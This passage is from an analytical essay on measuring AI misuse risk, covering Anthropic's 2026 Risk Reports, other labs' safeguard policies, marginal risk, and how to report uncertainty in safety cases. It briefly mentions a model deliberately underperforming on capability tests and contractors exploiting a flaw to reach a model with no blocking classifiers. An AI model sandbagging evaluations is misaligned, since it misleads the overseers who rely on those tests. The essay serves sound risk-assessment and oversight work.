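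That conclusion is probably right. If the 50,000 contractors were a random sample of science graduates, Righetti's central rate of 0.03 attempts per million people per year would imply about a 1-in-700 chance that any of them attempted an attack in those eleven months. But attackers could have sought the job for the access it gave. Red-teaming would have been the best cover, since the work included asking for dangerous information, and staff only sampled the red-teamers' conversations. If four of the 378 conversations had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 70 percent of the time. The search would also have missed any harmful conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

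Anthropic disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers in place. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

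The company then corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It explained that it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in the first report. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it had not found. This admission matters more for a safety case than the lapse, because every later rating depends on how complete the company's list of routes is.

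### What does "low" mean?

The correction shows how little information a verbal rating carries. Readers know that the risk in February was higher than Anthropic had thought, but not whether it was twice or a hundred times as high. They also could not tell from the February rating how much it depended on the classifiers running everywhere. If Anthropic had published a number, it would have had to publish a new one and explain the difference.

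The next table compares the ratings in the two reports.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |
| Misaligned or sabotaging AI models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |

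Accounts differ on how many ratings moved. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts two, the ones for known weapons and misalignment, and describes automated research as staying at "low". But Anthropic had published "very low" for automated research in February, so that rating moved too, unless the company had already changed it in between. (METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had concluded that the February report did not adequately support that rating.)

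All four risks now have the same rating, although they differ enormously in size and in how well anyone understands them. The rating could refer to the probability of a catastrophe, the expected harm, or the harm that Anthropic's models add. An event that could kill tens of millions of people can have a large expected harm even if its probability is low.

The ratings also mix the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Yet the company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. So "low" can mean either that the risk is somewhat higher or that the best estimate is unchanged but the company trusts it less. The first case calls for stronger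 safeguards and the second for better evidence first.

Anthropic has reasonable grounds for using words instead of numbers. It can't measure most of the inputs, and a figure such as "40 expected deaths a year" would attract far more attention than the reasoning behind it. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low figures, but they have the same incentive when they use words, and a conveniently low estimate is harder to detect in words. Anthropic could keep most of the advantages of words by publishing a key that gives the numerical range for each term. In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, each likelihood band covers a tenfold range. With a similar key, readers could have seen roughly how far the lapse moved Anthropic's estimate.

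### Probabilities for novel weapons

Anthropic has shown that it can be more specific. In February, it described a catastrophe with a novel weapon as needing three events: a well-resourced group tries to make one, it succeeds, and someone uses the weapon or lets it escape. It called each step plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". The August report puts numbers on the same steps, as described by thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

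- Each threat actor has a 1 to 10 percent chance of making an attempt.
- Each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19.
- If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that the weapon is used.

The overall probability ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 1 in 200,000 for one actor, and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 500. Each end of the overall range is ten times the corresponding product, which would fit an assumption of about ten threat actors.

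Readers can calculate expected harm from these numbers, but not from a verbal rating. Anthropic anticipates damage at least ten times that of Covid-19. If that means about 100 million deaths, the high end of the range gives 200,000 expected deaths a year and the low end gives 500. The word "low" can therefore cover a 400-fold difference in expected deaths. These figures don't estimate what Anthropic's models add, because it's unclear whether the probabilities include help from AI.

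Critics can also use the numbers to show where they disagree. thezvi argues that large states probably make attempts far more often than 1 to 10 percent of the time, and that the estimate for use is much too low given past accidents. He would put the total above 0.2 percent a year even without AI. If half of the ten actors made attempts, the high end of the estimate would rise fivefold, to about 1 in 10 per decade.

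As an illustration, Anthropic also says that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage a year. This holds for the larger figures in the February report, since 1 percent of $28 trillion is $280 billion, but the UN's figure of $8.5 trillion gives $85 billion. The company could do the same calculation for known weapons if it chose a probability.

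While adding these numbers, Anthropic changed its capability threshold for novel weapons. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team, and the company judged that its models could not. By August, it covered only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic now thinks its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Those models might have met the old one. There may be good technical reasons for the change, since nearly every useful research tool helps a little. But a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it should at least show how much additional harm could occur under the new definition.

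### Harms and benefits without figures

The Risk Reports leave out several quantities that a full estimate would need.

**Smaller disasters.** In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the worst possible harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It covers the statutory definition in separate documents, where the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that national legislation adopt a definition in line with California's, so it supports a numerical threshold in law but does not use it in its Risk Reports. An attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under the state laws but fall far below the harms rated in the reports, so readers can infer little from a "low" rating about how likely such an attack is.

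None of the four risks is a cyberattack by a criminal or a state. thezvi finds the omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves. SaferAI estimates that they could still cause large losses. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) does describe real cases of AI-assisted hacking, fraud and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases instead of typical ones, so we can't infer from them how often misuse happens or what it costs on average.

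Anthropic also claims in the February report that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it lists include discounts for non-profits, tools for biologists, and safety research that other developers can copy. It gives some figures, such as 10,000 scientists who used certain research tools in a four-week period, but none that a reader could compare with the harm from a pandemic. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument will have to rely more on this part of the report if the risks grow.

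Safeguards against novel weapons involve a more specific trade-off. Anthropic had not extended its strong classifiers to all the relevant uses, because blocking them could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. It wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. That doubt is legitimate, and an estimate of expected harm would help to resolve it. If the estimate were 200,000 deaths a year, society should accept a good deal of lost research to remove even a small part of the risk, but if it were 500, the lost research could easily outweigh the reduction in risk.

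Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. In February, it removed one of the eight routes, a whole section on safeguards, an appendix and several shorter passages. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a precise account of a weakness would help attackers. In August, Anthropic published a review of its draft generated with its own model, Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, the review criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and suggested that a more general description would have been safe to publish. A review generated with a company's own model is not independent, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

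### What OpenAI's definition of severe harm does

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike the verbal ratings, this definition gives readers a scale, but its financial threshold is very high. Anterola and colleagues put the cost of all cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so a cyberattack would have to cause a large share of that total to count as severe on financial grounds.

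OpenAI's definition also equates each casualty with very roughly $100 million in damage. The state laws imply $20 million, and Righetti values a death at $8.75 million. At his value, a cost-benefit analysis would treat 5,000 deaths as equivalent to about $44 billion in damage. Under OpenAI's definition, the deaths would be severe but the damage would not. OpenAI may have good reasons to care more about deaths than about money.

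OpenAI uses this definition to decide which dangers to track, and classifies models by what they can do. According to Axios, the company slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High, in its post *Path to Astra*.

A Critical rating would be the same whether OpenAI gave the model to ten trusted testers or to the whole public, although the expected harm would be very different. OpenAI didn't need to estimate that harm when it decided to slow the release, but it does need an estimate to decide how widely to release the model, because each additional group of users brings both benefits and potential attackers.

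### What Google DeepMind and xAI have published

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, so they could no longer rely on an inability argument for those models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review by ailabwatch, found that what they published instead varied widely. According to the review, OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they were robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind gave almost no information and did not even specify that it used classifiers to block harmful answers.

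Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply it literally, the company would have to estimate how many attacks a model would cause and how much damage they would do. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how it decided whether a model was above or below the threshold.

xAI published a number, but one that measures refusals. It reported that its models answered none of a set of harmful requests by default and 1 percent of them when the tester used a jailbreak. If an attacker needs 50 answers and each has a 1 percent chance, the attacker should expect to get none or one. But an average of 1 percent could also come from 99 methods that always fail and one that always works, and in that case a single attacker could get everything. ailabwatch also doubted the figures, because the model did not refuse some direct requests about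 a chemical weapon, though the safeguards may have been narrow on purpose.

The table compares how the four companies express harm, what they had published about biological safeguards by 2025, and what they wrote about competitors in their policies.

| | How it expresses harm or risk | Evidence on biological safeguards in 2025 | If competitors have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ratings in words, with the costs of past pandemics; a range of probabilities for novel weapons in 2026 | An outline and decent evidence | Could lower its own; a new policy in 2026 replaced this clause |
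| OpenAI | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | An outline and decent evidence | Can lower its own, on stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale", for cyberattacks | Almost none | Might not adopt its own safeguards in full |
| xAI | Share of harmful requests answered | Refusal rates, with little about its filters | No such clause |

The 2025 review also criticised the companies for not addressing the possibility that a skilled group steals a model's weights, which then spread to less skilled attackers. Anthropic addressed this in February 2026 as one of its eight routes and judged it unlikely. The scenario is important for an estimate of harm even if it is unlikely, because it would remove the safeguards for every attacker at once and the developer couldn't restore them.

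### The argument over marginal risk

The table's last column reflects a belief that a developer's safeguards matter less when attackers can go elsewhere. In the earlier example of five developers with equally capable models, each could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they added $10 million a year in expected loss.

There is still a serious argument for using marginal risk. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release will change. If an attacker could get the same help from a freely available model, withholding another one prevents no harm and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. ailabwatch, generally a critic of the companies, uses this reasoning to argue that misuse through a developer's own servers is a relatively small problem, because the developer only has to make sure that its model adds little to what attackers can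 already get from published, stolen or poorly protected models.

Each developer's share can look small while the total grows, as Anthropic's figure for jailbreaks shows. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one day in ten, and five equally capable models fail independently. An attacker can then find a way in on 10 percent of days with one model, 34 percent with four, and 41 percent with five. The fifth developer adds less than 7 percentage points, but the five together make an opening about four times as common as one model does. If the same jailbreaks worked on every model at once, the total would stay at 10 percent and the fifth developer would add nothing. The real total is presumably somewhere in between.

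For each of the three risks other than sabotage in its February report, Anthropic states that one rating describes both its own marginal risk and the industry-wide "absolute" risk. In the example, that rating would have to cover both 7 and 41 percent. Using one rating might be fair if both risks are tiny, and Anthropic believes that openings occur on fewer than one day in ten. But a reader can't tell whether the company estimated the two risks separately or judged them close enough to give them the same rating.

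Policies that let developers lower their safeguards when competitors' are weaker create another difficulty. OpenAI would do this only after confirming that another developer had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judging that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

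These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, but they don't fully prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose the safeguards at four developers stop 90 percent of attackers, and those at a fifth stop only 50 percent. Attackers use the fifth developer's model, so the other four could each weaken their safeguards to 51 percent without immediately raising the total risk. If the fifth developer later fixes its model or closes, the weakest remaining safeguards would stop 51 percent of attackers instead of 90 percent, and nearly five times as many would get through. A condition that safeguards return to their earlier level once the competitor improves would remove much of this problem.

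A narrow calculation of marginal risk can also omit the developer's effect on its competitors. In February, Anthropic listed ways its work speeds up other companies: they can copy its models' abilities by training on their outputs, learn from its research, or raise more money because Anthropic has shown that the business is profitable. Anthropic called these effects difficult to quantify and a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk. Because of them, the developer is partly responsible for the baseline against which its marginal risk is measured. If a company releases a dangerous ability first and competitors match it six months later, the company can't reasonably count their models as part of that baseline.

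Anthropic's February policy includes some protection against overusing the marginal argument. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. The first set of duties depends on the company's own rating of industry-wide risk, and without a published boundary between "low" and "high", outsiders can't tell when those duties should begin.

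The case for reporting marginal risk is strongest when the company also reports the total risk and names the models it uses as a baseline. The marginal figure helps a company decide whether to release a model, and a large one is a clear sign that the model offers attackers something new. A government deciding whether to regulate all developers needs the total, because a rule for the whole industry could prevent harm that no company could prevent alone. In the example of the five models, a regulator who saw only the marginal figures, each less than 7 points, would not know that attackers could find an opening on 41 percent of days.

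## How uncertain are the estimates, and how should the uncertainty be reported?

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* puts the yearly losses from one kind of ransomware attack aided by late-2025 AI at between $9 million and $1.75 billion. Even this wide range covers only one of the ways the estimate could be wrong. A developer also has to choose which number from such a range to compare with a risk threshold, and that choice can decide whether the model passes.

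### Four sources of uncertainty

| Source | Example | Can an interval express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | A major outage has a 0.3% chance each year, so nobody knows whether next year will bring one | Yes, as a range of yearly outcomes |
| Lack of knowledge | Experts put that chance anywhere between 0.1% and 1% | Yes, as a range for the chance or for the average loss |
| A wrong model | The analyst assumes that attackers never learn from failure | Only partly, by comparing several models |
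| Missing pathways | Attackers use a route that nobody included | No, unless the analyst adds a guess |

More data can reduce a lack of knowledge, but it can't reduce natural variation or fix a model with the wrong structure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use phishing as an example of the wrong structure. An analyst who treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in, because attackers use what they learned from 100 failures to design the next attempt.

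Readers need to know which kind of uncertainty an interval describes. If an outage costs $10 billion and its yearly chance is between 0.1 and 1 percent, the average yearly loss is between $10 million and $100 million. That range reflects a lack of knowledge about the yearly chance. A 90 percent interval for next year's actual loss would be zero to zero, because at least 99 years in 100 pass without an outage. Both intervals are correct, but showing a regulator only the second would be badly misleading because it hides the possible $10 billion loss.

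A two-level simulation can separate uncertainty about the inputs from random variation between years. The outer level draws a possible value for each unknown input, and the inner level simulates many years with those values. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension but use a single level to keep their method simple.

Murray and colleagues also make no allowance for pathways they have missed. Models like theirs normally include a "leak" term, a small extra probability that the harm comes about in a way the analyst has not described. They set it to zero, though they acknowledge that they have not included every pathway. They also say they favoured attacks with a historical record over new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, and argue that new combinations will be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true for a year, but an overlooked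 pathway can only add to the total harm, so setting the leak term to zero lowers the estimate.

### What averaging the experts hides

Experts disagree about many inputs because too little is known. The Delphi method, a common way of consulting experts, traditionally aims for consensus. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the organisers focus discussion on the largest disagreements but nobody has to agree or change their answer. This seems better, because pressure to agree would narrow the range of estimates without adding knowledge.

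The method used to combine the experts' final answers can greatly change the estimate. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that an attack kills more than 10,000 people in the coming year. Six say 0.01 percent and four say 1 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, the ordinary average is 0.41 percent, and the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.06 percent. No expert gave either of the last two figures. If two of the six switched to 1 percent, the median would rise from 0.01 to 1 percent, while the average would rise only from 0.41 to 0.6 percent.

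None of these figures shows that the experts split into two groups, and such a split usually has a reason. Perhaps the four think an attacker could avoid the police for a year and the six don't. Someone could investigate that, but only if the report mentions the split.

Murray and colleagues avoid some of this loss. In each run of their simulation, they pick one expert at random and take every factor from that person, so the results still reflect both camps. This also changes the average. Suppose one expert puts two factors at 1 and 1, and another puts them at 9 and 9. Averaging each factor before multiplying gives 5 × 5 = 25, while multiplying each expert's factors first gives 1 and 81, which average 41. The higher figure accounts for the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the other.

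Agreement between estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, ran a Delphi exercise with 50 simulated experts, all played by GPT-4o mini, a small language model. When they repeated it ten times to estimate how likely various doubts about a safety case were to be justified, the answers had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. They count this reproducibility as a strength, but 50 copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge and could agree on a wrong answer every time. The method also gives the most weight to experts whose answers change least between rounds, which favors experts who ignore good arguments.

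In a test on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the simulated experts tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong. This suggests that disagreement among them can indicate error, although the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Expert review doesn't catch every error either. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, and the researchers concluded that the process works. But he called two of the altered figures only "a little high", when one had been raised from 50 to 85 percent and the other from 70 to 90 percent. Together, those two changes would have more than doubled the attacker's estimated chance of success. Reviewers who see a number before forming their own view probably stay close to it, which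 is a good reason to have experts make their own estimates first.

### How errors multiply

Most estimates of harm are products of several factors, so their errors multiply too. Suppose there are four factors, and for each one the analyst is 90 percent sure that the true value lies between one third and three times the best guess. Analysts often model this kind of uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Each guess is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

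The standard deviation of each factor's logarithm is

*σ = ln 3 / 1.645 ≈ 0.67*

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is then √4 × σ = 2σ, so the 90 percent range extends by a factor of 3² = 9 either way. If all the errors go in the same direction, the standard deviation is 4σ and the factor is 3⁴ = 81.

The mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median, because very high values pull it up. For a distribution whose logarithm has standard deviation *s*,

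*mean = median × e^(s²/2)*

The table applies this to an invented model with a median of 100 expected deaths a year.

| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Fully dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% range, either way | Factor of 9 | Factor of 32 | Factor of 81 |
| Expected deaths per year, 90% range | 11 to 900 | 3 to 3,200 | 1 to 8,100 |
| Mean divided by median | 2.4 | 9 | 35 |
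| Mean | 244 | 930 | About 3,500 |

If the threshold T is 150 expected deaths a year, as in the earlier example of safeguards, a developer with the same evidence passes by reporting the median but fails by reporting the mean, even if the errors are independent.

As with Righetti's estimate for biological attacks, the mean is the right figure to compare with a threshold on expected harm, but it depends heavily on the part of the distribution that experts know least about. If the errors are fully dependent, the worst 5 percent of possibilities contribute about 85 percent of the mean. An analyst who dismissed those possibilities as unrealistic would get a mean of about 570 instead of 3,500.

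The shape of the distribution therefore matters too. Murray and colleagues use distributions with fixed upper limits to rule out impossible values. They warn that their method probably underestimates total risk where rare extremes dominate, and recommend modelling such extremes separately.

A third useful figure is the probability that expected harm is above T. In the example, it is 38 percent with independent errors and 44 percent with fully dependent ones. Dependence hardly changes this probability but multiplies the mean by about 15, so a developer that published only the probability or only the mean would leave out something important. A 38 percent chance of exceeding T would also trouble most readers who had seen only that the median was comfortably below it.

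### Where dependence comes from

Errors go in the same direction when they have a common cause. A skilled attacker is more likely to succeed at every stage, so an analyst who underestimates attackers' skill will set the probability of success too low at every stage. Murray and colleagues expect the largest common cause to be poor testing. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, every scenario that relies on the test results will be too optimistic. They think this possibility would outweigh any other input if they included it, but they leave that for future work.

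An analyst can include a common cause in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the events that lead to it. A single entry for "the tests understated the model's ability" can then affect every stage of every attack. When factors move together for unknown reasons, a copula can link them statistically. Touzet and colleagues recommend both tools. Murray and colleagues use a network but no copulas. They expect a higher chance of success to attract more attackers, but they don't link the two.

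Dependence doesn't always increase the risk. In the earlier example of five models whose safeguards each fail one day in ten, attackers find an opening on 41 percent of days if the failures are independent, but on only 10 percent if they all happen on the same days. Assuming that everything is dependent therefore doesn't guarantee that an estimate won't understate the risk.

### Confidence in the whole argument

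A safety case also makes claims that are not inputs to the calculation, for example that the safeguards will stay in place. The reader needs to know how likely it is that all of them hold. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20 predicts sun all day, that claim deserves 95 percent confidence. A safety case can likewise claim that expected harm is below T, and a reviewer can be 95 percent or 60 percent confident in the argument for it.

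Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers first check that the reasoning is valid and the evidence strong enough, then search for defeaters (ways in which a claim could fail), and only then calculate a probability. To calculate it, they can either multiply the confidence levels of the sub-claims (the product method) or add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100 percent (the "sum of doubts" method).

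| Confidence in each of ten sub-claims | Confidence in the whole, product | Confidence in the whole, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 95% |

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues. That part has seven elements, which together support the claim that the developer would take a model offline within seven days of the start of a new type of attack. With illustrative confidences between 60 and 90 percent, multiplying them gives 17 percent, while subtracting the summed doubts from 100 percent gives a number below zero, which counts as zero. For 95 percent confidence overall, every element would need 99.3 percent. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in one of the elements, the prediction that executives will shut down a profitable product within a day.

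The product method assumes that the sub-claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues say that summing the doubts assumes this too, but the sum gives a valid lower bound on overall confidence however the claims are related. For ten claims at 95 percent each, that bound is 50 percent, and it is exact when no two claims can fail together. If the ten claims could fail only all together, through a single event such as a budget cut, confidence in the whole would be 95 percent. Depending on how the claims are related, confidence in the whole could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent.

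Both methods penalise careful work, because every extra claim with any doubt lowers the result. A developer that states ten assumptions scores worse than one that leaves five of them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers raise the figure by hand to compensate, which is reasonable but subjective. A better remedy is to support the same claim with different kinds of evidence. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are wrong. A second red team using the first team's methods would add much less.

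Limited confidence in a safety argument is a serious problem when the risk limit is very strict. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective sets a limit of one in ten million per year. Suppose a calculation shows that a model meets this limit, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is one in 1,000 per year. That chance alone adds a risk of one in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times the limit. A more precise calculation would hardly help. The developer would have to find independent reasons to believe the argument, or make a weaker claim about the risk.

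In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantified confidence and only one had a positive view. A separate review found that methods for quantifying confidence sometimes gave implausible results, and that their advocates usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who propose such a method, say that the absolute values mean little and recommend using them for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. Barrett and colleagues tried quantifying confidence and agree. A table like the one above is still useful for showing that a conclusion may not be safe even if each of the ten assumptions behind it is fairly safe.

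### Doubts that remain

In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. Reviewers can refute the defeater with evidence. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. A minor doubt that remains is called a "residual doubt", and someone has to assess how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be and explicitly accept the risk.

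Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish residual doubts about the logic, the evidence, and whether valid reasoning fits the actual situation. Barrett and colleagues add doubts about outside conditions that the developer can't control. This addition matters a great deal for misuse because attackers and their targets both change after release.

The method doesn't explain how to assess the risk from a residual doubt, and Barrett and colleagues find a case where this assessment may be impossible. The cyber safety case relies on monitoring to catch new types of attack. If monitoring might be slow, the developer must estimate the harm from a late detection, but nobody can say how harmful an unknown type of attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability of targets to withstand and recover from any kind of attack.

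They also propose an order for investigating doubts, starting with those that threaten the logic or would force a redesign. They rank the rest by a score that adds the probability that the doubt is justified to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. In their example, evidence that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks scores 1.38, and evidence that a company might not follow its shutdown plan scores 0.85. Because the formula adds the two terms instead of multiplying them, a doubt that barely affects the conclusion can still rank high if it is likely to be justified and easy to check.

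### Conservative bounds or best estimates?

Touzet and colleagues describe Paté-Cornell's 1996 scale, which runs from naming a hazard, through worst cases, plausible upper bounds and best estimates, to full probability curves. Much of the disagreement about safety cases for misuse concerns the middle of this scale. Clymer and colleagues want the inputs to their uplift model to err on the side of overestimating risk, while an analyst comparing costs and benefits needs best estimates.

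A conservative bound is enough when expected harm stays below T even with pessimistic values for every input, because nobody then needs to argue about the exact values. But pessimistic inputs compound, as they did in the uplift model. In the four-factor example, an analyst might set each factor at three times its best guess, a value with only a 5 percent chance of being too low. The result is 81 times the median. If the errors are independent, the chance that the true value is higher than this is about 1 in 2,000, which is far more cautious than the analyst probably intended. If the errors are fully dependent, the chance is 5 percent.

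Bounds are also a poor basis for comparing risks. A developer deciding whether to spend on cyber or biological safeguards could choose wrongly because one team of experts was more cautious than the other. A bound covers only the pathways in the model, so calling it a worst case overstates what it covers.

The developer should probably try a conservative bound first and stop if it is below T. If it isn't, the developer should produce best estimates with their full range, rather than making the inputs less pessimistic until the result drops below T.

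### Do numbers give false precision?

Goemans and colleagues kept numbers out of their template because they feared false precision. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but acknowledge the danger. People tend to give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones, even when the figures are doubtful. An executive who reads "$103 million" may remember it but forget that the range went up to $1.75 billion.

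Murray and colleagues reply that a word such as "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a number. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and consistent yearly figures show no change, the model is probably wrong and its makers can look for the error. In their example, one of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per gang will rise once AI solves practically all of the BountyBench tasks. Security companies should notice a rise as large as the one predicted, whereas no comparable observation could contradict a rating of "low".

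This reply works better for common harms than for rare ones, since decades without a deliberate epidemic are only weak evidence against a forecast of one. Even for cybercrime, Murray and colleagues point out that AI abilities and attack rates change together, so it is hard to tell what caused what. They would like to publish predictions before controlled trials begin, then compare them with the results. That would test individual steps in a pathway to harm, even when the harm itself is too rare to observe.

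A single exact figure suggests more precision than the estimate has. Rounding the figures and showing the range removes most of this false precision, so it is a poor reason to replace numbers with verbal descriptions, which rest on the same uncertain judgement. Touzet and colleagues are right that a number is only as reliable as its assumptions, so a range from a bad model deserves no more trust than a verbal description.

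### What to report

A developer should publish the median, mean, and 5th and 95th percentiles of its estimate's distribution, and the probability that expected harm exceeds the threshold. It should also say whether the range reflects a lack of knowledge, natural variation or both.

The developer should add an exceedance curve, which gives the chance that harm exceeds each of several levels. A single combined curve hides how far the experts or data sources differ. The highest level of Paté-Cornell's scale shows this with a family of curves. The table gives such a family for the ten experts above, with invented figures.

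| Chance in a year of more than | Six experts | Four experts | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 1% | 2% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.01% | 1% | 0.41% |
| 1 million deaths | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.12% |

The experts nearly agree about small attacks, but their estimates for the largest attacks differ by a factor of 3,000. The average column shows neither the agreement nor the disagreement, and its last figure comes almost entirely from the four.

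Readers also need to know which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. If three independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way and a fourth by a factor of 10, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 20. Learning the fourth factor exactly would reduce this to about 7, while learning one of the others would reduce it only to about 16. A developer could publish this comparison to show where another study would be worth the money. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest finding which disagreement between experts affects the result most.

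The developer should explain what each side of that disagreement believes and what evidence would change its mind. It should also show how the result changes under a different model structure and name the pathways the model leaves out. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a simple chart with separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the confidence. They also advise stating the chance of harm instead of the chance of no harm, because people take more risks after reading "a 90 percent chance of no harm" than after reading the equivalent "a 10 percent chance of harm."

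## What must be recorded for an outsider to check an estimate?

To repeat a developer's calculation, an outsider needs every input and its source, not just the median, mean and range of the estimate. To test the estimate later, they also need to know which model and period it covers and what evidence would change it.

### The contents of a checkable record

The invented entry below contains what an outsider would need to check the estimate. In it, the developer claims that its model adds less than $30 million a year to losses from invoice fraud against small companies in one country.

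| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Model A, version 3.2, on the developer's own servers, with refusals, classifiers and account bans; excludes versions that customers have retrained |
| Date | 1 November 2026, for the following 12 months |
| Threat model | One person with up to $1,000 emails false invoices to companies with fewer than 50 employees |
| Baseline data | 1,000 successful frauds a year: police recorded 500 in 2025, and a survey suggests that half of victims don't report |
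| Number of fraudsters | 2,000 without the model (police estimate); 2,200 with it (range 2,000–3,000; judgement of three employees) |
| Attempts per fraudster | 50 without the model; 60 with it (range 50–80; timed trial) |
| Chance of success | 1% without the model; 1.2% with it (range 1–1.5%; same trial) |
| Loss per success | $40,000 in both cases (range $25,000–$60,000; police records) |
| Calculation | 2,200 × 60 × 1.2% × $40,000 − 2,000 × 50 × 1% × $40,000 = about $23 million |
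| Omitted pathways | Phone calls with cloned voices; fraud through stolen customer accounts |
| Findings that would reopen the estimate | Police record more than 875 successful frauds in a year; the classifiers fail for more than a week; the developer releases a new version |

An outsider can redo this sum in a minute and see that the number of fraudsters is the first input to question. If the model brings that number to about 2,430 instead of 2,200, the added loss reaches $30 million and the claim fails. The higher figure is only about 10 percent above the best guess and well inside the stated range, and the estimate comes only from three of the developer's own employees.

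The figure of 875 recorded frauds comes from the same calculation. If half of all victims report, it corresponds to 1,750 actual frauds and $70 million in losses, which is $30 million above the baseline. Because the developer fixed the figure in advance, it can't easily decide afterwards that 900 was within expectations. The developer could still argue that the count rose because more victims had started to report, so someone would have to repeat the survey too.

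The developer should also keep every earlier version of the entry. If it overwrites the old figures when it revises the estimate, nobody can check how accurate they were.

### What existing standards cover

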